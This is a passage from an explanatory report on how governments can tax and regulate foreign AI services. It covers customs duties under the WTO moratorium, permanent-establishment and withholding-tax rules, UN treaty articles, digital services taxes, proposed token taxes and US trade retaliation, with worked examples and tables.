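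The United States belongs instead to a second group, whose members have promised since May 8 not to charge duties on transmissions among themselves. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, lists 25 co-sponsors as of September, up from 23. They include the EU, Japan, South Korea, Mexico and the United Kingdom.

The difference matters for AI because many providers are American. A country that had joined only the first group could apparently still charge duty on a purchase from an American company, unless another agreement prevented it. Many countries have one. Jose cites a study of nine recent US tariff deals, several of which permanently bar the partner from charging duties on electronic transmissions, usually under threat of higher tariffs on its goods.

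In 2018 Indonesia became the only WTO member known to have created a tariff heading for software and other digital goods. Under this pressure, it has since promised the United States that it will remove the heading, even though the rate was set at zero.

### What duties would raise

Hebous and colleagues cite estimates that duties on digital products would raise between 0.01 and 0.33 percent of government revenue. VAT on the same transactions could raise as much or more, and businesses that can deduct VAT would not be taxed on their inputs.

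These estimates cover digital products that have replaced physical imports, such as music, films and games. AI services mostly replace paid work or nothing at all, so a duty on them would have a different base. If a country spent 1 percent of its GDP on foreign AI and charged a 5 percent duty, it would collect 0.05 percent of GDP even if the duty did not reduce purchases. That is roughly 0.15 percent of tax revenue for a country with the average OECD tax take of about 34 percent of GDP.

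Supporters of duties have a better argument in countries with weak tax administrations, which often find it easier to collect money at the border than to tax consumption or profits. But AI services don't pass through customs posts. Officials would have to decide what the dutiable product was, what it was worth, when it arrived and which country it came from. An answer from an American model, run in Frankfurt and sold by an Irish subsidiary, could plausibly come from at least three countries: the United States, Germany or Ireland. In practice the state would probably have to rely on the provider's own sales records, as it does with VAT, and would need much the same administrative system.

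Jose also reports the case for duties as industrial policy. Poorer countries can't match rich countries' subsidies, so a tariff may be the only affordable way to protect new digital firms. Critics reply that only countries with large markets could sustain protected firms, and that businesses in other countries would pay more for their tools. The second objection is stronger for AI because so many kinds of business buy it.

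### The deadlock since July 2026

No country had introduced such a duty by July 2026, according to Hebous and colleagues. Jose doubts that many will soon, given the practical difficulties. CSIS, a Washington think tank, is more pessimistic in its *World Trade Organization Ministerial Post-Mortem*, arguing that some governments already have a mechanism in place and could activate it quickly.

WTO members have not restored the moratorium. Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension in May, which left Brazil, in Kanth's account, as the only country insisting on the usual two-year extension. Since then, much of the argument has been about the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. India, Pakistan, Brazil and the United States questioned its legal status in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). In October the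 United States criticized the WTO's director-general for agreeing to hold the agreement's ratification documents, and the EU defended her.

The October meeting ended without a decision on the moratorium, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. On November 30 the director-general told members that substantive talks had not resumed in any area of negotiation, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). The next ministerial conference is due in 2028. Until members reach an agreement, the moratorium does not bind countries outside these commitments, but any duty on American AI services would risk the retaliation that the United States has threatened in its bilateral deals.

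## Income tax on AI providers without a local office

A country that wants a share of a foreign provider's profit has to tax the provider's income, because VAT and customs duties don't apply to profit. Tax treaties usually forbid such an income tax unless the provider has a permanent establishment in the country.

Most tax treaties follow one of two templates, the OECD's model convention or the United Nations' (the UN Model), which gives more taxing rights to the country where income arises. Under both, a company has a permanent establishment in a country if it has a fixed place of business there, such as an office, a branch or a factory, or a dependent agent, a person who regularly concludes contracts there on its behalf. A provider can sell over the internet without either. The Lisbon accountant opens an account on a website, accepts the standard terms and pays by card, and nobody from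 the provider works in Portugal.

Without a tax treaty, a country can define taxable presence as it likes. Mostly poor countries have this freedom. Treaties cover 83 percent of the services that high-income countries import but only 11 percent of those that low-income countries import, according to *The UN Tax Convention Draft Protocol on Cross-Border Services* (2026) from ICTD, a research center on tax and development.

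### A server as an office

Under the OECD's commentary on its model tax convention, a server can be a fixed place of business, even with no staff, if it is at the foreign company's disposal. This is because a server is equipment with a physical location, whereas a website is software and has none. A company that only pays someone else to host its website doesn't have the server at its disposal.

AI providers mostly rent their computers, so this distinction matters. If a provider's model runs in Frankfurt on machines that Amazon operates and shares among many customers, the provider probably has no permanent establishment in Germany. A provider that rented a whole cluster and decided what ran on it would be more likely to have one. It also couldn't easily use the exemption for preparatory or auxiliary activities, because running the model is the service it sells. Courts may look at control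 more than ownership. In 2025 India's Supreme Court found that a foreign hotel group had a permanent establishment in hotels that it ran but did not own.

A server in Frankfurt, however, gives Portugal no claim to tax the provider's income. A country whose residents use the service can rely on servers as grounds for tax only if it can bring them onto its own soil. In *Data Localization as Tax Nexus*, Bowler Smith and Le (2026) argue that data-localization laws, which require certain data to stay in the country, can do this. They studied the law in Vietnam, Indonesia, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. They argue that a provider that complies by setting up dedicated inference computers under its control can meet both the fixed-place test and the disposal test without any employees on site. They propose a "control and co-location" test to separate ordinary compliant hosting from arrangements that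 create a taxable presence.

This argument rests on legal texts, and providers would certainly contest it. They could also avoid having a permanent establishment by buying capacity from a local cloud company that keeps control of the machines. A tax office that relied on the argument might therefore send more business to local hosts without gaining a permanent establishment to tax. Bowler Smith and Le also warn of double taxation and recommend safe harbors, which are arrangements that tax offices promise not to challenge.

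### An AI agent that signs contracts

Under the dependent-agent rule, an American software company would have a permanent establishment in Portugal if a salesman in Lisbon regularly negotiated with Portuguese customers and closed sales for it. The rule may not cover an AI agent doing the same work, because the rule refers to a person who acts in the country. An AI agent is not a legal person and may be running in Oregon.

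Nyamongo, in *Rethinking the Nexus Rules in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the difficulty to the concept of permanent establishment itself, which assumes a fixed location and human activity. Autonomous AI breaks the link to human activity, and lawyers haven't settled whether to treat it as a tool, an agent or a form of capital. Lucas Gribinski argues in *Tax Notes International* (2026) that the OECD's definition of permanent establishment fails for autonomous AI, and in a second article there a week later that existing reforms also fall short.

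If the definition of a taxable presence were rewritten to include AI agents, an agent that sold a software company's products would create a presence for that company, not for the provider whose model powers the agent. The provider would become taxable only if its own agent sold its own subscriptions.

### Significant economic presence

India, Indonesia, Colombia, Kenya, Nigeria and Slovakia have changed their domestic law so that a company can be taxable without any physical presence, under a test usually called significant economic presence. According to Hebous and colleagues, India sets thresholds for revenue and for interaction with users in the country, while Colombia looks for deliberate and systematic dealings with its market and a minimum number of customers. A popular AI service could meet tests like these with no server or agent in the country. The European Commission proposed a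 similar rule in 2018, but the EU never adopted it.

Treaties limit these laws, because most still let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence there. The Nairobi accountant's supplier is an American company, and the United States has no income tax treaty with Kenya, so Kenya can apply its law in full. It may still struggle to collect from a company with no staff or property there. India does have a treaty with the United States, which an American provider can rely on.

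India's experience also suggests that a new test creates new disputes. In October 2025 the government think tank NITI Aayog reviewed India's move from its older "business connection" test to one based on significant economic presence. According to EY (2025), the review found that tax authorities and tribunals had applied the rules inconsistently, which had led to disputes.

### A taxable presence with little taxable profit

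Once a country has shown that a provider has a taxable presence there, called a permanent establishment, it still has to decide how much of the provider's profit arose there. The standard method treats the permanent establishment as a separate company and estimates what an independent firm would earn for doing the same work with the same equipment and risks. An AI provider's researchers, model and commercial risks are mostly outside the country. If the permanent establishment exists only because a law says so, it has no staff, equipment or risks, and so little or no profit under this method.

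Local servers would bring the host country slightly more tax revenue. Bowler Smith and Le would give that country a routine return for hosting and running the service, and leave the residual profit with the places where the company develops the model and prepares the data. Suppose a provider has revenue of 1 million in a country, spends 400,000 on running servers there and makes an overall profit of 200,000. If an independent hosting firm would add 8 percent to its costs (an illustrative figure), the country could tax 32,000 of that profit. At a 25 percent rate it would collect 8,000, compared with 50,000 if it could tax the whole profit.

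Germany might collect no income tax from an AI provider that has no staff there. *Artificial Intelligence and Unstaffed PEs* (Blumers and Kahle, 2025) explains that under German rules, a permanent establishment without staff is taxable where the people in charge of it live. Other OECD countries tax it where it is located. When one country follows the German approach and another doesn't, both may tax the same profit, or neither may tax it.

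Some governments have avoided the calculation by charging a percentage of sales. Kenya's significant economic presence tax works much like a tax on turnover, according to Hebous and colleagues, and Nigeria collects its version by having the payer withhold it. These taxes are easier to collect, but they don't depend on whether the provider made a profit.

### Taking the tax out of the payment

With a withholding tax, the customer deducts a percentage from the bill and sends it to its own tax office. This suits purchases by businesses, because the tax office needs only a customer it can hold responsible, not access to the provider's accounts. The method is harder to apply to households. Paraguay makes banks and other financial intermediaries withhold the tax when consumers buy foreign digital services, and Uruguay does the same for online video and audio.

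Suppose a company pays a foreign provider 1 million for AI access, and the company's country charges a 10 percent withholding tax. Serving the company costs the provider 800,000 if its profit margin is 20 percent and 950,000 if its margin is 5 percent. The table shows the provider's profit before home-country tax.

| | Provider bears the tax | Customer bears the tax | Treaty sets the rate to zero |
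|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays in total | 1,000,000 | 1,111,111 | 1,000,000 |
| Tax withheld | 100,000 | 111,111 | 0 |
| Provider receives | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Profit left at a 20% margin** | **100,000** | **200,000** | **200,000** |
| **Profit left at a 5% margin** | **−50,000** | **50,000** | **50,000** |

If the provider bears the tax, it loses half its profit at the higher margin. At the lower margin, the tax is twice the profit, so the provider loses money on the sale.

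The second column shows a gross-up clause, a contract term that requires the customer to pay enough extra that the provider still receives the full price after tax. The customer pays 1,111,111, of which 10 percent (111,111) goes to tax and 1 million to the provider. The provider's profit stays the same, and the domestic company bears the tax. The state gains less than the table shows because the domestic company deducts the extra 111,111 as an expense. With a 25 percent tax on company profits, that deduction reduces company tax revenue by 27,778, so the state gains only 83,333 overall.

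The provider's home country can give a credit for the foreign tax, but it normally limits the credit to its own tax on the same income. At the US federal rate of 21 percent, the tax on a profit of 200,000 is 42,000, so a provider that had paid 100,000 abroad would get no relief for the other 58,000. If its margin were 5 percent, the unrelieved amount would be 89,500. The National Foreign Trade Council, a lobby group for American companies, says that firms also lose credits through paperwork, timing differences and disputes over whether a treaty permitted the tax (NFTC 2026).

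Most of the big service-exporting countries grant no credit for taxes on remote services unless a treaty requires it, according to ICTD. Providers therefore have more reason to want a gross-up clause, which makes the customer cover the tax. If a country imposes the tax unilaterally, its own companies may end up paying much of it.

It is uncertain how much of the tax providers actually bear. Hebous and colleagues cite research that associates higher withholding taxes with lower imports of royalties and technical services. Some of that drop may come from multinationals shifting less profit abroad, and some from local firms giving up services they needed. The trade data can't separate the two because they don't show which payments were between related companies.

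In the bookkeeper example, a 10 percent tax borne by the provider would raise 3 when the AI costs 30, or about 9 percent of the lost revenue, and 8 when it costs 80, or about 17 percent. The tax recovers more when AI is expensive, as VAT does, but unlike VAT it raises nothing if a treaty with the provider's country sets the rate to zero.

### Which UN articles cover an AI subscription?

Tax treaties usually bar withholding taxes on ordinary business profits, but many allow a reduced rate on royalties (payments for the use of intellectual property), and some allow one on fees for technical services. The United Nations has been widening these exceptions in its model treaty, and payments for AI access fit some of them better than others.

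Article 12A of the UN Model, added in 2017, lets the payer's country tax fees for managerial, technical and consultancy services. It would cover a foreign engineer's fee for advising a Portuguese firm, whatever software she used. It probably would not cover a standard AI subscription, and it excludes anything individuals buy for personal use. The difficult case is a firm that buys technical advice from an AI model instead of an engineer. *AI Prompt Engineering and the U.N. Model Treaty* (de Lima Carvalho, de Campos Martins and Bez-Batti, 2024) discusses how AI affects the treatment of cross-border service payments under the two model treaties.

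Article 12B, added in 2021, covers automated digital services, which a company supplies over a network with very little human involvement. Paid AI access fits this description almost exactly, whether the buyer is a business or a household. The article's list of these services includes cloud computing. The UN's commentary suggests a rate of only 3 or 4 percent. According to Regfollower, the commentary also advises countries to consider that a high rate might raise prices for consumers and take too much of the income of providers with high costs.

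A provider can choose to be taxed on its profit under Article 12B instead. The country multiplies the provider's local revenue by its overall profit margin and taxes 30 percent of the result at its ordinary company rate. A provider with local revenue of 1 million and a 20 percent margin would owe 15,000 at a 25 percent company rate, compared with at least 30,000 on the gross payment. At that rate, any provider with a margin below 40 percent would pay less tax with this option, and one that made a loss would owe nothing.

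A UN expert committee agreed on Article 12AA in 2025. It replaces Article 12A and covers fees for services in general. AI access would fall under it if a court found that Article 12B did not apply. Several committee members objected that Article 12AA shifts taxing rights from the country where people do the work to the country where the customer is based.

The widened royalties article adds payments for the use of software, even when the customer gets no rights in the copyright. A company that licensed a model and ran it on its own computers would therefore be paying a royalty. It is less clear whether payments for online access are royalties, because the customer only sends and receives text and never holds a copy of the model. The traditional view treats such payments as business profits, but some countries disagree. Courts are working out the limits for similar services. In May 2026, Tax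 Notes International reported that a Polish court had again restricted withholding tax on hosting.

These articles are only templates until two countries put them in a treaty. Hebous and colleagues found provisions like 12A in existing treaties but none like 12B or 12AA in any treaty in force. A country could copy Article 12B into its own law, but Eversheds Sutherland's *First to finish* points out that this would generally not affect an existing treaty until the two countries renegotiated the treaty. Portugal therefore cannot use Article 12B to tax an Irish supplier for now.

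### Pillar One

The OECD's proposed global solution, Pillar One, would have let countries tax a share of the profits that the largest multinationals make from local customers, even if the companies had no physical presence there. Participating countries would also have withdrawn their digital services taxes, which apply to revenue from certain online services. Pillar One required enough countries to sign and ratify a treaty, which hasn't happened. Hebous and colleagues call the plan stalled, and a commentary in *Tax Notes International* in May 2026 declared it dead.

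The plan would have done little to tax AI companies anyway. It covered fewer than 100 corporate groups and less than 2 percent of global profits. It applied only to groups with more than 20 billion euros in revenue and a profit margin above 10 percent, so an AI company with large sales and heavy losses would have paid nothing under it.

### The UN tax convention

The United Nations is negotiating a framework convention on international tax cooperation, with a separate protocol on cross-border services. The first full draft of the protocol came out on July 20, 2026. It would let countries tax fees for services, automated digital services and insurance premiums even if the recipient has no permanent establishment there. According to EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026), the draft defines automated digital services much as Article 12B does and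 likewise includes cloud computing. AI access would almost certainly qualify as an automated digital service.

The draft gives countries more grounds to tax than the UN Model does. For automated digital services, the grounds are where the consumer lives, where the end users are, where their data comes from and where the payment comes from. If a Portuguese company paid for AI access that its staff in Angola used, both countries might have a claim. *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026), from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, reports that delegates at the August session broadly supported a rule against such overlaps but did not agree on which ground should come first.

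Negotiators have left the tax rates blank. Providers could choose to pay on profit, but the draft replaces the formula in Article 12B with "a reasonable allocation" of profits. Switzerland and France called this unworkable, and Kenya thought it open to abuse. One likely form of abuse, according to ICTD, is for a group to sell through a subsidiary that earns very little, because the draft looks at the profits of the company that provides the service, not those of the whole group.

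The biggest unresolved question is how the protocol would affect existing treaties, which cover more than 80 percent of cross-border services. If those treaties took priority over the protocol, it would change little outside the poorest countries. European delegates want each government to choose which of its treaties the protocol affects. The United States, home to many of the leading AI providers, has left the talks, so its treaties would stay as they are.

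Business groups object to the whole approach. NFTC cites a study by Oxford Economics for the International Chamber of Commerce. The study estimated that lost trade, investment and growth would cancel out the revenue developing countries gained from a tax like Article 12AA. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, replied that the study overstated the costs and understated how much revenue withholding taxes protect. Both sides have an interest in the outcome and are forecasting the effects of a tax that no treaty yet contains.

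*Tariffs by Another Name* (Cole 2026, Tax Foundation) makes a more basic objection. It says a software firm with servers in Virginia would owe income tax in dozens of countries merely because it had customers there, although it used none of their public services. Supporters of the new taxes answer that the customer's country loses tax revenue when a local firm deducts the payment from its taxable profit. This argument is strongest for business purchases, because households usually can't deduct an AI subscription.

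The sixth round of talks opened in Nairobi on November 30, 2026. By the end of the first week, delegates were still debating the main convention's articles on harmful tax practices, disputes and the exchange of information. The Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page updated during the talks, reports that Ireland, speaking for the 27 EU members, asked for optional protocols to complement existing agreements. Three more rounds are due in 2027, and the committee is supposed to send final texts to the General Assembly in September 2027. If countries cannot reach consensus on the protocol, they can adopt it by majority vote, but it would bind only those that ratified it.

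## Digital services taxes and taxes on tokens

Several governments have introduced digital services taxes (DSTs) without waiting for a treaty. These taxes take a small percentage of large companies' revenue from certain online services in the country. Governments designed DSTs to fall outside tax treaties, so a company can owe one without having a permanent establishment there. Legislators and researchers have since proposed a similar charge on AI use, usually called a token tax.

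### How a DST works

France's digital services tax (DST) applies to revenue from online advertising and online intermediation, which means running a platform that connects buyers with sellers. A corporate group owes the tax only if it earns more than 750 million euros a year worldwide and more than 25 million in France. The group pays 3 percent of the revenue from these services that comes from users in France. If that revenue is 100 million euros, the tax is 3 million, even if the group made a loss.

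Most other DSTs work in much the same way, according to Hebous and colleagues. Companies locate the users who see an advertisement by their internet addresses, location data or profiles, and locate marketplace sales by details such as a delivery address. The tax depends on where the user is, not where the payer is. If a Portuguese hotel buys advertisements from an American platform and people in France see them, France can tax that revenue even though nobody in France paid anything. France could not collect a withholding tax on this sale, because that would require a payer in France.

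In most countries that have a DST, it raises less than 0.1 percent of total tax revenue. In the United Kingdom, 18 groups paid the tax for 2020–21, and five of them paid about 90 percent of it.

### Do existing DSTs cover AI?

Hebous and colleagues compare the DSTs of nine countries. The last column below applies each country's list of taxed services to AI subscriptions and metered access to models.

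| Country | Rate | Status | Services taxed | Paid AI access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | In force | Online advertising | No |
| France | 3% | In force | Advertising, intermediation | No |
| United Kingdom | 2% | In force | Social media, search engines, marketplaces | Usually not |
| Italy, Spain | 3% | In force | Advertising, intermediation, transfer of user data | No |
| Canada | 3% | Halted | Advertising, intermediation, transfer of user data | No |
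| Türkiye | 5%, falling to 2.5% in January 2027 | In force | As in Italy, plus streaming and some cloud computing | Possibly |
| Nepal | 2% | In force | All digital services from foreign sellers | Yes |
| India | 2% | Repealed in August 2024 | All digital services from foreign sellers, and goods sold online | It would have |

The main European DSTs therefore do not tax the sale of AI work. They might apply to a provider that earns money in other ways, such as showing advertisements beside a free chatbot's answers or taking a commission on purchases. In Britain, a chatbot that people use to search the web might also count as a search engine, though the provider would surely contest it. Even then, the British threshold of 500 million pounds counts only worldwide revenue from the taxed services, so an AI company with billions in subscription revenue and few advertisements would fall below it.

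A government could add AI subscriptions to the list. But businesses buy a lot of AI, and they can't deduct a DST as they can VAT. A manufacturer would build the tax into its prices, and its customers would pay VAT on top of it.

### Who bears a DST?

Hebous and colleagues studied trade between pairs of countries from 2005 to 2023. They compared imports of digital services with imports of other services, before and after countries adopted a digital services tax, and made the same comparison in countries that did not adopt one. This method, called a triple difference, controls for any change that affected all of a country's imports from a given partner and for any worldwide change in demand for a type of service.

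After a country adopted a digital services tax, its imports of digital services fell by a statistically significant amount relative to its other service imports. The paper plots the effect for each year with its margin of error but does not give a single overall percentage.

The fall suggests that customers paid at least part of the tax, because if foreign companies had absorbed it all, prices would have stayed the same and customers would have had no reason to buy less. This is weak evidence, and the paper calls it suggestive. The trade category used for digital services covers telecommunications, computer and information services, most of which DSTs don't tax, while official statistics count advertising elsewhere. The countries in the comparison also adopted their taxes between 2019 and 2022, when travel, a large part of the "other services", collapsed in the pandemic and then recovered.

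Prices give more direct evidence of who bears the tax. Google adds a surcharge to advertisers' bills of 5 percent in Austria, 3 percent in Spain, 2.5 percent in Italy and 2 percent in France and the United Kingdom. The surcharge roughly equals the tax in Austria, Spain and the United Kingdom, and covers most of it in Italy and France. Hebous and colleagues also cite research that found Amazon passed much of the tax to the merchants on its platform, who passed it on to shoppers. According to a forecast made before the French tax took effect, consumers would bear about 55 percent of the burden, businesses using the platforms 40 percent and the internet companies only 5 percent.

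In theory, a platform with almost no running costs might keep its prices unchanged and pay the tax out of profit. AI providers don't fit this case well, because every answer uses computing time. A revenue threshold that exempted smaller rivals would make it harder for the large providers to raise their prices, so they would bear more of the tax themselves.

### A surcharge on the token bill

Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on AI use itself, in the form of a percentage surcharge on what providers bill for tokens, applied at the point of sale. Only providers with revenue above a threshold would owe it. The tax would apply only to final consumption, so AI services sold to other businesses would be exempt.

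Under the proposal, the cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, calculate the tax and report it to the government. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running one. They would also have to log tokens, with safeguards for users' privacy.

The government can't simply trust the provider's own count. A provider could bill its customers for one number and report a smaller one, or split the same text into fewer tokens. It could also run a cheaper model than the one it names, or leave out the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. The cloud company would therefore work through up to three audits, moving to the next only if the previous one failed:

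1. In a black-box audit, it compares the reported count with its own logs, without seeing how the model produced the answer.
2. If that fails, the provider pays a norm rate, which assumes the average token use for that type of model and language. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway.
3. As a last resort, the law makes the provider show outside auditors how the model generated the answer. Companies would resist this white-box audit to protect their intellectual property.

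Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do the first two reliably, so a government that started today would have to go straight to the third.

The customer's country would collect the tax. A provider that moved its inference from Oregon to a low-tax country would still owe the same tax for a customer in Greece, and Greece would receive the money even if it had no AI company or large data center. Irwin and colleagues see this as the main advantage over a higher tax on AI companies' profits, which companies can escape by moving.

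The exemption for business use weakens their case, though. They present the token tax as a robot tax, meant to remove the advantage tax law gives machines over workers. But the Lisbon accountant who replaces her bookkeeper with AI is a business customer, so she would pay nothing extra. The tax would fall on households, and to them it would feel much like a higher VAT rate on AI.

### Languages, self-hosted models and clouds that won't report

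The number of tokens in the same sentence varies by language and by model. Kravcenko adds in *As the US debates taxing AI, why should Latvia care?* that the count also depends on compression and on caching, which reuses text the model has already processed. A fixed charge per token would therefore be arbitrary. A charge of 1 euro per million tokens would also double the price of a model that costs 1 euro per million but add only 4 percent to the price of one that costs 25 euros.

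A percentage surcharge rises with the price, so it accounts for differences between models but not between languages. Suppose a lease comes to 30,000 tokens in English and 45,000 in Greek. The Greek reader pays 50 percent more for the same work, and 50 percent more tax. Irwin and colleagues would set separate rates by language. In this example, the Greek rate would have to be 6.7 percent to produce the same tax as a 10 percent rate in English. Officials would have to revise the rates every time a provider changed the way its model splits text into tokens.

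A percentage tax may not need a token count. The invoice already shows what the customer paid, and a provider registered for VAT already reports its sales to households. Counting tokens is useful mainly for flat monthly subscriptions and free accounts, which aren't billed by the token.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines also has no token bill, and no cloud company counts its tokens. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a core weakness. They suggest an international register of advanced AI chips and ways to monitor the chips. Under their exemption, though, a company using such a model for internal work would owe nothing. The problem becomes serious if a government also taxes business use, because every large customer then has a reason to host its own model. At least the tax office can usually visit such a company, which it can't do with a foreign provider.

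The proposal has no remedy for a foreign cloud company that refuses to report. Greece could order a cloud company in Oregon to log the tokens sold to Greek users, and could fine it for refusing if it had a subsidiary or other business in Greece. Otherwise Greece could ask the American authorities for help, collect from customers or their banks, or block the service. The cloud company might not know which users were Greek, because it works for the AI provider, which holds the billing addresses. A user country would probably do better to charge the tax on the provider's invoices and collect it with the VAT return.

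### Proposals in Washington and London

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The House sent it to two committees.

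A company would pay the larger of two sums. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a legislation-tracking service, gives them as 2 percent of the market value of the tokens the company processes and 3 percent of its receipts from AI services and certain dealings with related companies. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that these rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less and rise as it increases.

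The token calculation raises the tax when a provider gives much of its service away. A provider that sells 100 million dollars' worth of AI and gives none away would owe 3 million on its receipts. If it also gave away 100 million dollars' worth through free accounts, its tokens would be worth 200 million and it would owe 4 million. The bill would thus tax free accounts, which VAT and most DSTs can't do, at least where the provider shows no advertisements.

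The bill also covers business use. A company that deploys an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs would pay the tax itself. This could be hard to enforce, because officials would have to establish why a company spent less on staff, and companies usually have more than one reason.

The money would go to the US Treasury, whereas revenue from the tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would go to the customer's country. PRIA lists exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses but none for sales abroad. If the tax applies to exports and providers pass it on, foreign customers such as the accountant in Lisbon will help pay for child care jobs in the United States.

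*Taxing times*, a paper by the political scientist Ben Ansell for IPPR, a left-leaning think tank in London, also proposed an AI token tax in August 2026. The tax is one of several measures meant for a future in which AI concentrates wealth and perhaps causes mass unemployment, not for the next budget. The others include a progressive tax on consumption and, in the most extreme case, a tax on the "unearned rents" of AI. Ansell expects a token tax to depend on international cooperation, because the government would have to audit AI companies continually. Casar's bill depends much less on such cooperation, since most of the companies it targets are American.

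### Taxing computation

A government could instead impose a FLOP tax, which would charge for the floating-point operations, or elementary calculations, that AI chips perform to produce the tokens. Irwin and colleagues accept that it might be easier to audit than a token tax, but point out that it would shrink as models became more efficient. If a provider produced the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations, it would pay half the tax while replacing just as much human work.

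American legislators have proposed taxing things that are easier to measure, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. In August 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on the gross receipts of companies operating data centers in the United States. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a charge of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten measures aimed at data centers alone.

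Only countries that host data centers can use these taxes. Kravcenko writes that a domestic AI tax is hardly worth discussing in Latvia because there is nothing to tax. Riga does have a 10-megawatt data center for AI and other heavy computing, but even if it ran at full power all year, Salinas's charge would raise less than $900,000.

Companies can also move computing more easily than they can move customers. Analysts at the Tax Foundation warn that Wyden's plans to withdraw tax breaks from American data centers may drive investment abroad. Kravcenko thinks Latvia might gain from an American tax by becoming "a compute tax haven of sorts", although most of the taxable profit would stay with foreign owners. Brookings researchers quoted by Leddy doubt that a tax specifically on AI would do much of what its supporters want. They expect it to slow adoption without raising enough to ease the country's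 debt, and would rather reform capital taxation in general.

### One service, taxed at both ends

The host country can tax an AI service when the provider sells it, and the user country can tax it again when the customer buys it. Suppose a bill is 100 before tax, the host country charges a 10 percent token tax, and the user country has a 5 percent DST that covers AI and a 20 percent VAT. If the provider passes on every tax in full, the bill grows like this:

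| | Tax added | Bill so far | Who collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before tax | – | 100.00 | – |
| 10% token tax | 10.00 | 110.00 | Host country |
| 5% DST | 5.79 | 115.79 | User country |
| 20% VAT | 23.16 | 138.95 | User country |

The DST adds 5.79 rather than 5.50 because it applies to all the provider's revenue, including the part that covers the DST. Most businesses recover the 23.16 of VAT, so they pay 115.79. A household, or a bank that can't deduct VAT, pays the full 138.95.

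Tax treaties relieve double taxation of income, so they probably wouldn't help when two countries tax the same tokens. Britain's digital services tax (DST) excludes half the revenue from a sale that another country's DST also covers, but that relief is only for other DSTs. Countries avoid double taxation with VAT by not charging it on exports. They could do the same with token taxes, or agree that only the customer's country may charge one.

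Even all three taxes together would often not change a firm's decision to automate. In the bookkeeper example, where the worker costs 100, a firm that deducts VAT would pay 34.74 for an AI service priced at 30 and 92.63 for one priced at 80, so automating would be cheaper at either price. An exempt clinic would pay 111.16 for the service priced at 80, so keeping its bookkeeper would cost less.

### American retaliation

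Most companies that pay DSTs are American, and the United States has treated the taxes as a trade dispute. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. The Office of the US Trade Representative opened cases against the DSTs of 11 jurisdictions in 2019 and 2020, according to its *Section 301 Investigations*. It closed the cases against Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom in November 2021 and dropped its action against Türkiye and India in December 2022, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In return, the countries agreed to replace their DSTs with Pillar One, but they kept the taxes when that plan stalled.

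In February 2025 President Trump told officials to consider reopening the cases. He also imposed broad emergency tariffs that year, which the Supreme Court later struck down. *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations Into Excess Supply, Forced Labor Prohibitions* (Semmel, Braverman and Sprenkel, 2026) describes how the administration then turned to Section 301 to rebuild its trade policy. White & Case's *USTR initiates Section 301 investigations of 16 US trade partners* lists DSTs among the subjects of planned cases.

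The threats became more specific during 2026. In April, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his office had drafted possible actions against several countries' digital trade barriers and would use them if negotiations failed (Hubacker 2026, *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*). In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new DSTs (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). The findings USTR (2026) announced against 14 economies in November concern excess manufacturing capacity, not DSTs.

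American pressure has worked better at preventing new DSTs than at removing old ones. Canada called off its tax in June 2025, just before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it. India had already repealed its broad 2 percent levy and ended an older one on online advertising in April 2025. Türkiye will halve its rate in 2027. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom still had their DSTs in July 2026, according to Hebous and colleagues, as did Nepal.

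More recently, the United States has sought promises in advance through Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which it has signed since 2025 and which set its tariffs on a partner's goods in return for concessions. By May 2026 it had finalized nine, with Malaysia, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Argentina, Bangladesh, Taiwan, Indonesia and Ecuador. All nine partners promised not to impose digital services taxes (DSTs) that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" matter because a DST with a high revenue threshold can apply equally to all companies on paper but fall almost entirely on American ones.

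A token tax limited to the largest AI providers would probably meet the same objection, since most of those providers are American too. A tax on every seller might be safer, because negotiators in the Pillar One talks left general charges per unit or per transaction, such as a fixed fee per download, outside their definition of a DST. But without a revenue threshold, the tax would also apply to the small domestic companies that Irwin and colleagues want to spare. VAT avoids the objection because it already applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, and a country that has signed one of the nine agreements can still charge it on AI.

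## Domestic regulation, data localization and foreign access to data

Governments have difficulty regulating foreign AI services, as they do taxing them, because the provider may have no staff or property in the country. Lawmakers usually respond by basing the rules on what happens inside the country, regardless of where the servers are. The EU did this in its AI Act, a 2024 law that bans some uses of AI and puts conditions on others classified as high-risk. The act also sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

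### When a foreign system's output reaches the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever the seller is. Under *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it also covers providers and deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their work) outside the EU when people inside the EU use the system's output.

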